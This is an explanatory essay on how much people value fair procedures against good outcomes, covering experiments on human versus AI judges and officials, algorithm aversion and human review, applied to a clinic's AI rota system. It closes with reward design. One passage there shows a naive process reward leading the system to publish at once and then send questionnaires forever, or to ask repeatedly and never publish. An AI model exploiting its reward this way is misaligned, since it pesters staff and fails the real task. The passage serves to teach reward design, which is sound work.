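The 8.9 per cent includes more than *d*. A nurse who sets her own hours can collect her children from school, so she gets a better outcome as well as a better procedure. The laboratory experiments removed this instrumental value, but questions about jobs include it. For people who like deciding for themselves, the figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the value of the procedure than to an estimate of it.

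Hypothetical choices also have no real consequences, so they may not match what people would do in practice. Maestas and colleagues followed up with their sample and found some evidence that respondents' later job moves matched the preferences they had stated. People who already had a job feature also valued it more than people who did not. This could be because workers look for jobs that suit them, or equally because they come to like what they have.

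Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais gave applicants for entry-level jobs at a national call centre real choices between different combinations of pay and working arrangements. Applicants strongly valued working from home, but most did not value a flexible schedule, while a minority would have given up a lot of pay for one. Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar found a similar divide among New York University students, with women willing to give up 7 per cent of their pay for the option of part-time hours and men only 1 per cent. If the clinic let everyone set their own hours and cut pay by 8.9 per cent to match the national average, it could leave most of its staff worse off. It would do better to let each employee choose between flexible hours and the extra pay.

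## Whether it matters that a machine decides

In almost all of the research, the judge, manager or fellow player who made the decision was a person. The clinic's staff would be dealing with an AI system, so the findings about people's preferences for procedures may not apply to them. Staff may place little value on giving their views if no person is listening. But Freundt and colleagues found that people would pay only about half as much to make a choice themselves when the alternative was a coin flip as when it was another person deciding, so some staff may mind a machine's decisions less than a manager's.

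A nurse could object to the system because she expects it to write a worse rota than the manager would, which lowers *u*(*x*), the value she expects from the outcome. She could also object because she dislikes having a machine decide about her holidays, even if the rota is just as good. That dislike is a process preference and belongs in *d*. The clinic needs to know which objection it faces, because a few years of good rotas should remove her doubts about quality but may not change how she feels about a machine deciding.

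### Human and AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings that differed in who decided. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 participants each read one story about a man who either fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail until his trial on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decider was a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. Some versions gave the man a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. The stories also varied in whether an outsider could follow the decider's reasoning.

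On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. In a second experiment, run in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. Reasoning that people could follow and a hearing each raised ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments.

In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered both improvements as no less fair than a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It works only if the human procedure was poor to begin with, because people still see a human who also holds a hearing and explains the reasoning as fairer. A system that asks the clinic's staff and explains its decisions might seem just as fair as a manager who wrote the rota alone in an office, but probably not as fair as one who went round the ward asking everyone.

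People still valued a hearing when an algorithm decided, though perhaps less than when a human judge did. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points with a human judge and 0.13 with an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but both were in the same direction.

The participants were also judging a stranger's case. In Thibaut and Walker's mock trials, people whose own case was at stake responded to features of the procedure that observers ignored, so a real defendant might react to an algorithm differently than these participants did.

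### Reasons for the individual case

Public authorities often have to explain their decisions in writing, which a machine can do cheaply. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much such explanations help with 4,250 people in Germany. Everyone read about an asylum seeker who wants to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Each case ended with an official letter. Some participants saw letters signed by a human, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

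The letters came in five versions. The first gave only the decision. The second added that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", which does not explain the decision, and the third listed the general criteria. The last two applied the criteria to the case. In the daycare example, the mother learned from the causal explanation that the centres she had chosen were full, and from the counterfactual one that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

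Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings into a seven-point index. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for the scenario and participants' backgrounds.

| Version of the letter | Gain over no reasons, human | Gain over no reasons, automated | Remaining gap in favour of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
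| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal explanation | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Giving reasons about the individual case removed about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining gap was statistically reliable for the mother, but not for the asylum seeker or the student. Reasons also mattered more than whether the letter was human or automated, since an automated letter with a causal explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human letter without reasons.

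Individual reasons may help a machine more because people assume that an official has looked at the file but doubt that a machine has. This would also explain a difference from the experiments on judges, where reasoning that people could follow helped humans and algorithms about equally. In those experiments, participants read only that someone could trace how the decider weighed each factor, and John was not told why he had lost.

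The index can't show whether the reasons improved the procedure or made the refusal look more correct. Ratings of the decision and of the treatment correlated at .88, so participants hardly distinguished between them. Either way, a reason such as "Three people asked for Christmas Eve and you had it last year" should do far more good at the clinic than a link to the holiday policy.

### Doubting machines or disliking them

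To find out why algorithms received lower ratings, Chen and colleagues asked participants how often the decider would be right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They then used a mediation analysis of the second experiment to estimate how much of the ratings gap each answer accounted for. Accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent, thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, understanding for 12.0 per cent, and voice for only 2.0 per cent.

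On these figures, most of the gap comes from doubt about how well machines decide. If the four shares can be added, they leave about 29 per cent of the gap to be explained by dislike of machines as such and anything else the questions missed. But someone who dislikes machines may well also rate them as less accurate, and the analysis would then count that dislike as doubt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis rests on strong assumptions they can't test.

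The bail story described both the judge and the algorithm as predicting "to a very high degree of accuracy", but participants still trusted the algorithm's accuracy less. Telling people that two deciders are equally good does not ensure that they believe it. If they still rate the algorithm lower, that alone is not evidence that they dislike algorithms, because they may doubt its accuracy.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) provides evidence against a general dislike of machine decisions. In an experiment, 292 participants doing a prediction task could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant who was equally accurate, and they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. However, a prediction task is not a ruling on anyone's claims, and people may care more about having a human judge when somebody stands to lose.

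In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones and rated joint decisions much like human ones.

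If people mainly feared that algorithms make mistakes, a cursory human review should have reassured them only a little. They may overestimate how many errors such a review can catch, but the simpler explanation is that many people prefer a procedure in which a human has the final authority, whatever the human does with it. This explanation conflicts somewhat with the mediation analysis, unless "accuracy" in that analysis stood partly for something else.

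Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Based on the 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues also warned of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. At the clinic, a manager who approves every rota without opening it could satisfy most of the staff without protecting them from a bad rota.

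People still rated machines that decide alone as less fair, which suggests that growing familiarity with AI has not yet removed the gap. These results can't show whether the gap has shrunk since 2020, because the cases and participants differ.

### Letting people adjust the result

Human control can also come from the people who use the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 laboratory participants predict real high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

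In a second experiment with 816 people online, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. Of those who could not change its forecasts, 47 per cent chose it, compared with 71 per cent of those who could move them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent of those who could move them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so it had little instrumental value. Most people with that limit did not use all of it, and moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. People apparently wanted some control over the forecasts but cared little about the amount.

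People seem to have this preference whether the forecasts come from a machine or a person. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a further study that people preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. Both sources were bound to make mistakes, and people may like being able to intervene when they think they see one.

Later studies have confirmed the basic result with smaller effects. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 73.9 per cent of participants chose a model they could adjust, compared with 51.1 per cent for one they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made little difference: 63.9 per cent chose the transparent model and 60.2 per cent the opaque one. Explanations did raise fairness ratings in the experiments on judges and officials, where people were assessing a decision about someone else. Participants in the 2025 study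 were choosing a tool for their own task, and knowing how it worked did not let them correct it.

Sele and Chugunova found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations increased the preference for the algorithm by only 7 percentage points, from an already high level. It also made the final decisions less accurate, because participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst. But in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, adjustment improved accuracy, probably because participants would otherwise have relied on their own, much poorer forecasts, and the gain from using the model far outweighed any harm from adjusting it.

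The clinic's staff can't choose whether to use the system, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. But letting each person move one day in a draft rota would take little effort, and the experiments suggest that a small concession may achieve most of what a large one would. The clinic would still have to check that the swaps don't leave a shift uncovered.

### When people prefer the machine

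People sometimes want a machine to decide from the start. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions, although their own participants favoured humans in admissions, among other areas. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Worries about human bias did not explain the preference.

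Participants nevertheless rated decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mostly on how much they got and on their own ideas of fairness. People can therefore choose a decision-maker beforehand and still be less satisfied with its decisions. For example, clinic staff who voted for an AI system to set their rotas might still be less happy with them than with rotas made by a person.

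People may find it easier to speak up to a machine, because a human manager can take offence. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked Chinese participants to imagine working under either an algorithm or a human manager. In the first of three experiments, 186 people rated, on a nine-point scale, how willing they would be to express their views on matters such as a badly organised work process. The average was 7.13 for the algorithm and 6.70 for the human.

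The second experiment, with 198 people, included a case much like the clinic's, in which work was unevenly divided within a team and the leader proposed a new allocation and asked for opinions. Willingness to speak was 7.15 with the algorithm and 6.26 with the human. The difference was smaller and not statistically reliable when the problem was a conflict between colleagues. Staff might readily tell the system that they have worked too many weekends, but not that they can't bear to share a shift with someone.

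In the third experiment, 453 people also rated the algorithm as fairer, by 7.53 to 7.05, and felt safer expressing their opinions to it. This sense of safety was a much better explanation for their greater willingness to speak than fairness alone. All three experiments used imagined situations, and real employees might worry about who else reads what they tell a system.

These fairness ratings contradict the American and German ones, and either the country or the situation could explain why. Wang and colleagues point out that people in earlier research on algorithmic managers often just received orders, whereas the algorithm in their own study asked for suggestions. The human decision-maker also differs, because a manager controls an employee's pay and promotion and may remember a complaint, while a judge has no continuing relationship with John Smith.

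People may also be willing to speak to a machine without valuing the chance to do so. A receptionist may tell the system about a custody arrangement that she would never mention to her manager, and get a better rota as a result. Her openness raises the instrumental value of asking her, but whether she feels more respected may depend less on the system than on whether she thinks the clinic installed it to listen to her or to avoid having to listen.

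## Fair procedures weighed against good outcomes

A nurse who has to work on Christmas Day may accept it more readily if the clinic's AI system asked for her views first, but she would be happier still with a rota that gave her the day off. To say how large a process preference is, researchers have to measure the effects of process and outcome in the same people and on the same scale. Two attempts to do this, one in the courts and one in politics, seem to contradict each other.

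Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied people and companies in federal lawsuits over injuries and contracts. The courts had sent these cases to arbitration, in which a neutral person hears both sides and makes an award. Litigants could accept the award or reject it and go to trial. In both of their studies, this decision was more closely related to how fair litigants thought the procedure was than to the award, whether the award was measured objectively or by litigants' opinions of it. Even companies relied heavily on fairness. This fair process effect appeared in a decision with a good deal at stake, since rejecting the award meant going through a trial.

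Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about political decisions. They ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, people said what they wanted on an issue such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and then read how their municipality had decided. The other nine involved real decisions in which school classes received money, worth $290 on average, and discussed whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party.

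The experimenters picked the procedure at random. Some experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives, and others compared a better and a worse version of the same procedure. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

Across the 27 experiments, people who got the decision they wanted scored an average of 0.33 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of acceptance than those who did not. A more open or direct procedure raised acceptance by 0.04, which is 13 per cent of the outcome's effect. The outcome had a reliable effect in all 27 experiments, and the procedure had a reliable effect in seven of them. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice the procedure's, but by their estimates it was between seven and eight times as large on average. In the nine experiments with real money,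 both effects were smaller, and the procedure's was 11 per cent of the outcome's.

The average covers very different procedures. Letting a class discuss the question before experts made the decision raised acceptance by only 0.015, while winning raised it by 0.177. In another experiment, some classes voted, and the experimenters then made them vote again to favour the side that had lost. Compared with this rigged procedure, an honest vote raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half as much as winning did. That is one experiment with 210 students, but it suggests that rigging a procedure lowers acceptance more than improving a decent one raises it. If so, the clinic would lose more if a manager quietly rearranged the answers than it would gain from a longer questionnaire.

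### Judging a procedure and undergoing one

The two teams reached different conclusions largely because they measured procedure differently. Lind and colleagues compared the award with litigants' opinions of the procedure, while Esaiasson and colleagues compared the outcome with the procedure itself, which they had varied. Winners find the same procedure fairer than losers do, so opinions of a procedure partly reflect the result. In the Swedish experiments, getting the favoured decision raised fairness ratings by 0.23 on average, while a better procedure raised them by only 0.12.

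A further experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults from a national sample, makes it possible to trace both influences step by step. Participants read that either a local referendum or the municipal council had decided whether to ban begging, a live controversy at the time. The referendum raised rated fairness by 0.123. Each full point of rated fairness went with 0.467 more acceptance. The part of the referendum's effect that ran through fairness was therefore

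0.123 × 0.467 ≈ 0.057

The referendum also had a small negative effect that did not run through fairness, of −0.034, which leaves a total of about 0.02. The same calculation for getting the favoured decision gives

0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.416

The procedure's total effect was 6 per cent of the outcome's and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the effect of winning runs through the fairness ratings, so it is misleading to compare the figure for rated fairness, 0.467, with the 0.295 for the direct effect of winning. A researcher who saw only those two numbers would conclude, like Lind and colleagues, that fairness matters more than the result. In Lind and colleagues' study, too, much or all of the effect of litigants' views of the outcome ran through their judgements of the procedure.

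Some of the conflict may still be real. Esaiasson and colleagues cite the psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind, who suggested that procedures matter less when people react together to a policy than when an authority deals with them one by one. An arbitrator rules on one litigant's case, while a ban on begging applies to everyone in the municipality. A holiday rota falls somewhere in between, since one decision covers the whole clinic but each person gets their own days.

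### Questionnaires at work and in politics

Most research on fair procedures relies on ratings, as the study of litigants did. Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 journal articles in 2009 and found only 52 that reported experiments varying the procedure. Only three of those examined whether people accepted the decision.

Ratings can be badly misleading. Suppose the clinic's system treats ten nurses the same way. Five get the days they wanted and rate both the method and the rota 6 out of 7. The other five don't, and rate both 3. Perceived fairness and acceptance then have a correlation of 1, but the procedure was the same for everyone, so it can't have caused any of the difference. Contented people may also rate everything highly, an objection Hanglberger and Merz raised about surveys of job satisfaction.

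Pooling many studies in a meta-analysis cannot remove this problem if the studies share it. In *Justice at the Millennium*, Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) pooled 183 studies of fairness at work. They separated procedural justice (how fair people think a procedure is) from distributive justice (how fair they think its results are). The table shows how strongly each predicts workers' attitudes and behaviour when the other is held fixed, as are ratings of how politely and openly managers behaved.

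| What the ratings predict (Colquitt and colleagues) | Weight of procedural justice | Weight of distributive justice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the result | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Trust | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Opinion of the organisation | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Withdrawal from the job | −0.10 | −0.51 |

Fair results matter more than fair procedures for how people feel about those results and whether they withdraw from the job, but fair procedures matter more for how people feel about the job and the organisation as a whole. Procedural justice has 1.85 times the weight of distributive justice for job satisfaction, and 0.31 times the weight for satisfaction with the result. Both figures compare people's opinions of how fair the procedure and the result were, so they don't measure the value of a procedure relative to an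 outcome.

The two opinions also overlap heavily. Their correlation, corrected for measurement error, was .67, rising to .77 in studies whose questionnaires combined several aspects of fair treatment. Ratings of a procedure's fairness correlated .57 with the fairness of the result and .51 with process control, or influence over what the decision-maker hears. As in Sweden, people seem to judge procedures at least as much by their results as by how much say they had.

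Once Colquitt and colleagues held constant the fairness of the result and several other features of the procedure, process control had a weight of only 0.03. This doesn't show that having a say is unimportant, because one of those other features, whether the procedure takes into account the opinions of everyone affected, overlaps heavily with process control. The experiments that varied voice directly leave little doubt that people find a procedure fairer when they have had a chance to speak.

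In 2013, Colquitt, Scott and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis, *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, which used 493 samples to examine how perceived fairness is related to behaviour. Employees who felt fairly treated did their own work better and gave more voluntary help. Trust, commitment, a sense of support from the organisation and a good relationship with the supervisor helped explain these links, but not why these employees also did less to harm the organisation. Emotions also played a part. If these links are causal, a clinic that consults its staff would benefit gradually, as they come to trust it, and a single consultation about one rota would show little of the benefit.

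Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2024) pooled 69 samples with 50,814 respondents in *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*. The average correlation between rated procedural fairness and political attitudes was .43, about the same for real situations as for imaginary ones. In a simple linear model, differences in rated fairness would therefore account for about 18 per cent of the differences in attitudes. The results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

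Gulevich and colleagues also cite meta-analyses showing a similar pattern in policing and the courts. People who think that officers and judges act fairly are more satisfied with them, see them as more legitimate, agree more with their decisions and are more willing to cooperate. But favorable outcomes could explain some of this pattern, since a driver who gets off with a warning has reason both to be satisfied with the officer and to think the officer acted fairly. To isolate the effect of fair treatment, researchers would have to vary how officers behave while keeping the fines the same.

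Rated fairness correlated more strongly with attitudes to political institutions (.51) than with attitudes to particular laws, plans and decisions (.40). This matches the workplace results and may explain why officials and researchers still recommend fair procedures even though these barely affect acceptance in experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that a fair procedure could build trust in an authority over time, even if it does not make people accept a particular decision.

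### When the result is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld collected results from 45 independent samples and found that the procedure usually matters more to losers than to winners, a difference that an average such as 13 per cent doesn't show. One of their examples is an experiment by Jerald Greenberg, who paid people for clerical work, some fairly for their performance and others unfairly. He also varied whether the method of assessing their work was valid and how considerately the experimenter treated them, and then measured how much money they stole. People stole most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

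Others found the same pattern in field studies of layoffs, pay freezes and smoking bans, and in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Invented figures for the clinic, with satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, show its form:

| | Christmas off | Working at Christmas |
|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 9 | 6 |
| Not asked | 8 | 3 |

Being asked adds 1 point for staff who get Christmas off and 3 points for those who have to work. In the same figures, getting Christmas off adds 3 points for staff who were asked and 5 for those who were not. In the simple sum, the fixed amount *d* therefore becomes *d*(*x*), which depends on the rota. Being asked is worth 2 points on average, half the average value of the day off, but neither the staff who get Christmas off nor those who work gain 2 points from it.

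Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss several explanations. Robert Folger's is that people who lose under a bad procedure can easily imagine that a proper one would have treated them better, which turns disappointment into anger. Older models of fairness also fit, because someone who has just lost has a greater need for a procedure likely to bring better results next time, or for a sign that the group still respects them. The main exception is that losing under a fair procedure can be worse for people's opinion of themselves. A receptionist who misses a promotion after a careful review may think less of her own abilities than if the manager had drawn a name from a hat.

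The review does not show how strong or how common the pattern is. Its summary table covers only studies that found a significant interaction, so it does not count those that looked for one and found none. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured things as different as theft and trust in management. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for a similar interaction in their Swedish data and found none. Greenberg's experiment is still good reason to take the pattern seriously in matters of pay and personal treatment, because he varied both the procedure and the result and observed what people did.

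### Freedom of choice against money

Giving people a choice seems to show the opposite pattern, mattering less when the result is bad. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020), 79 students played salespeople under two on-screen managers. One manager told them to handle each customer as they liked, while the other told them which option to pick and made them repeat the task until they obeyed. The payoffs were random and the same under both managers, so choosing brought no financial advantage.

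On a nine-point scale, students rated their satisfaction with a gain at 7.14 when they had chosen and 6.59 when they had not. For a loss, the ratings were 2.43 and 2.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment, 108 students drew cards worth $1 to $9 after learning that most people averaged $5. DeCaro and colleagues counted anything below $5 as a loss, although nobody had to pay. On an 11-point scale, choosing added 0.72 points to satisfaction with a gain and 0.23 to satisfaction with a loss. Across gains and losses, choosing raised satisfaction by 0.47 points, while getting a gain instead of a loss raised it by 6.07. The effect of choosing was therefore about 8 per cent as large as the effect of the outcome, the same share as in the sales task.

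The students then imagined doing the card task again and picked which manager to work for. The controlling manager always paid more.

- When the difference in pay was $1, 64 per cent preferred the manager who let them choose.
- At $2, this fell to 36 per cent.
- At $8, it was 7 per cent.

The typical student would therefore give up between $1 and $2 to choose. Students again valued choice less when the result was poor. When the offers differed by $1 to $4, they took the lower-paid one 38 per cent of the time if both paid more than $5, and 30 per cent of the time if both paid less.

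The students' satisfaction ratings imply a much lower price. An average gain of $7.50 was $5 more than an average loss of $2.50 and brought 6.07 more points of satisfaction, or about 1.2 points per dollar. At that rate, the 0.47 points from choosing are worth 39 cents. Students may have offered more because the sacrifice was imaginary, or because they saw the two managers side by side, which made the difference vivid.

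They may also have been paying to avoid a bully. The controlling manager told students "Always do as I say", which most people would dislike even if they did not care about choosing. In the sales task, a computer also made some decisions at random for 64 of the students. With one exception, they were not reliably more or less satisfied in those rounds than under either manager. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the contrast between a person who supports one's choices and a person who overrides them. Some of the 8 per cent therefore probably reflects a preference for being treated civilly.

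DeCaro and colleagues attribute the weaker effect for losses to attention, since people facing a loss concentrate on the money. This seems to conflict with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding, but people who lose under an unfair procedure can blame whoever ran it, whereas those who chose freely have nobody else to blame. For the clinic, asking staff before it assigns the Christmas shifts may matter most to those who end up working them. Letting staff choose between two shifts they hate may do much less.

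People may give up more to be heard than to have a choice. DeCaro and colleagues describe a survey by Tom Tyler in which retirees compared two imaginary investment plans. One offered average returns and a chance to discuss their needs and worries with an adviser, and the other offered above-average returns without the discussion. Sixty-two per cent chose the plan with the discussion. The survey did not give the returns in dollars, so the amount they gave up is unknown, and some may have expected the adviser to find them a more suitable plan.

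### The Swiss exception

Frey and Stutzer's Swiss interviews, in which more direct democracy went with about three times as large a gain in life satisfaction for citizens as for foreigners, point to a much larger value. If the foreigners' gain of 1 unit reflects better policies, the citizens' gain is

3 = 1 (better policies) + 2 (the right to take part)

On this reading, the procedure is worth 200 per cent of the outcome, against 13 per cent in the Swedish experiments. The figures differ mainly because the studies define the outcome differently. The Swedish students compared getting their way with not getting it. The Swiss figure covers only the extra benefit of policies in a canton with somewhat more direct democracy. That benefit may be small, and if so, almost any procedure would look valuable by comparison.

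The figure of 200 per cent also depends on how else the cantons differ. Those with more direct democracy are mostly German-speaking. German-speaking Swiss people may report higher satisfaction for cultural reasons that foreigners, many of whom grew up elsewhere, do not share. If so, citizens would show a larger gain than foreigners even if they did not care about voting. If language accounted for 1 of the citizens' 3 units, the value of taking part would fall from 200 to 100 per cent of the value of better policies. Comparing cantons within the same language region would be a fairer test.

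### Putting the results on one scale

The experiments on lotteries and wages express the value of a procedure as a share of the outcome's whole value, while those on winning and losing express it as a share of the difference between the better and worse outcomes. Suppose a nurse values a rota with Christmas off at 10, one without it at 6, and being consulted at 0.5. Being consulted is then worth 5 per cent of the better rota's value, but 12.5 per cent of the difference between the two rotas. For the same preference, the second share is larger than the first unless the worse outcome is worth nothing or less.

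Even with this correction the scale is rough, because acceptance, satisfaction and money are not interchangeable. Without the Swiss study, the shares range from about 5 to 25 per cent. Most people in these studies valued a fair or free procedure, but not nearly enough to make up for a bad result. The procedure could still determine the choice between two rotas that are almost equally good, and a system that predicts requests well will often have several such rotas to choose from.

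| Result | Value of the procedure | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, 27 experiments | A more open or direct procedure | Getting one's way instead of not | 13% |
| Esaiasson and colleagues, national sample | A referendum instead of a council decision | Getting one's way instead of not | 6%, not reliably above zero |
| DeCaro and colleagues, satisfaction | Choosing instead of obeying | A gain instead of a loss | 8% |
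| DeCaro and colleagues, job offers | Choosing instead of obeying | The $8 between the lowest and highest pay | 13–25% |
| Frey and Stutzer | The right to take part in politics | The benefit of better policies | 200%, less if language matters |
| Freundt and colleagues | Choosing between equal lotteries | The whole expected value of a lottery | 5% |
| Bartling and colleagues | Keeping control of a project | The whole value of the lottery that came with control | 17% |
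| Maestas and colleagues | Setting one's own schedule | The whole wage | 9%, closer to an upper limit |
| Lind and colleagues | Fairness of arbitration, as litigants judged it | The award | Cannot be converted: the judgements partly reflect the award |
| Colquitt and colleagues, 183 studies | Fairness of procedures, as workers judged it | Fairness of results, as workers judged it | Cannot be converted: compares two opinions |
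| Gulevich and colleagues | Fairness of political procedures, as people judged it | No outcome | Cannot be converted: nothing to compare with |
| Brockner and Wiesenfeld | Fair instead of unfair procedures | Good instead of bad results | Cannot be converted: gives a direction but no size |

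## What a reward function can and cannot say about procedures

In most of the studies that allow a comparison, people value a good procedure 5 to 25 per cent as much as a good result. A designer can use this range to decide roughly how large a process term should be, but not how to write one, and the obvious ways of writing it go wrong.

In the earlier example, publishing a good rota at once gave the clinic's AI system a return of 10. Asking first delayed the same rota by one step and lowered the return to 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so the system had no reason to ask.

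The designer might then add a reward *d* for each questionnaire. Let *d* be 1, and let the system send questionnaires at any time, even after publication. The designer hopes that it will ask once and then publish, which returns 1 + 9.5, or 10.5. But the system can do much better by publishing at once and then sending a questionnaire at every step forever. An endless run of questionnaires is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, at the step when it starts, so this plan returns

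10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29

More generally, a system that sends *k* questionnaires, publishes, and then goes on asking forever gets a return of

20*d* + 0.95^*k* × (10 − *d*)

This is highest when *k* is 0, unless *d* is at least 10. So unless asking earns as much reward as the rota, the staff keep getting questions about a rota that is already on the wall.

Blocking questionnaires after publication creates a different problem. If *d* is above 0.5, asking once and then publishing beats publishing immediately. But if nothing in the system's state records that it has asked, it faces the same choice at the next step, asks again, and never publishes. If *d* is below 0.5, it never asks. It can ask once and then publish only if *d* is exactly 0.5, where the two choices tie.

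Both failures come from using a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The staff want the system to ask before it publishes, so they need a history-dependent reward, which depends on earlier parts of the trajectory.

### Adding a memory

A single bit of memory is enough to fix the example. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the system has asked everyone. The designer stops paying for questionnaires and instead adds *d* to the reward for publishing if the bit is 1. With *d* at 1, the returns are:

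| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Publish at once, whether or not questions follow | 10 |
| Ask once, then publish | 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 |
| Ask twice, then publish | 0.9025 × 11 = 9.93 |

If *d* is above about 0.53, the system now asks exactly once, before it publishes. The reward is Markov again because the enlarged state includes the only fact about the past that the reward depends on.

With the bit, the reward also doesn't have to be the simple sum *u*(*x*) + *d*. Because the whole reward comes when the rota is published, it can depend on the rota and the bit together. If being asked matters more to those who end up working at Christmas, the designer can make *d* larger for rotas that disappoint more people.

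*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this kind of memory. A reward machine is an automaton with a finite number of states, separate from those of the environment. Each event picked up by a detector can move the machine to a new state, and that state determines which rewards are available. In the paper's example, a robot has to take coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the machine is in the state that follows picking up coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward.

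A reward machine for the clinic can separate asking from hearing the answers:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Questionnaire goes to all staff | Waiting | 0 |
| Not asked | Rota published | End | *u*(*x*) |
| Waiting | Everyone has replied, or a week has passed | Heard | 0 |
| Waiting | Rota published | End | *u*(*x*) |
| Heard | Rota published | End | *u*(*x*) + *d* |

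All other events leave the machine's state unchanged, so a second questionnaire adds no reward. Publishing before the replies arrive gives a reward of only *u*(*x*), without the extra *d*. The system needs the machine's state as an input when it chooses an action, because otherwise it can't determine whether asking is still worthwhile.

A reward machine with one state can represent any Markov reward. With more states, it can also represent rewards that depend on a finite list of patterns in the history, such as "asked, then heard, then published", provided that each is a regular expression, which a finite automaton can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that regular expressions can't express unlimited counting, so a reward machine can't keep an unbounded tally of Christmases worked.

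### A task that no Markov reward captures

Without added memory, a designer cannot express every task through a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that, for each form, there are some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

In one of their counterexamples, a system has two actions and two states, and must take a different action in each state. The clinic has an equivalent problem if the manager doesn't mind whether the system consults people but insists that it treat doctors and receptionists alike. The system deals with the doctors first and the receptionists one step later, and it may consult both groups or neither, but not just one.

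Let the reward be *a* for asking the doctors and *b* for skipping them, and let it be *e* for asking the receptionists and *f* for skipping them. The returns are:

- ask both: *a* + γ*e*
- skip both: *b* + γ*f*
- ask only the doctors: *a* + γ*f*
- ask only the receptionists: *b* + γ*e*

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + γ(*e* + *f*), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. Adding a bit that records what happened to the doctors solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the system for doing the same with the receptionists.

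Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Markov rewards failed to capture some of these sets under nearly all the conditions they tried. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

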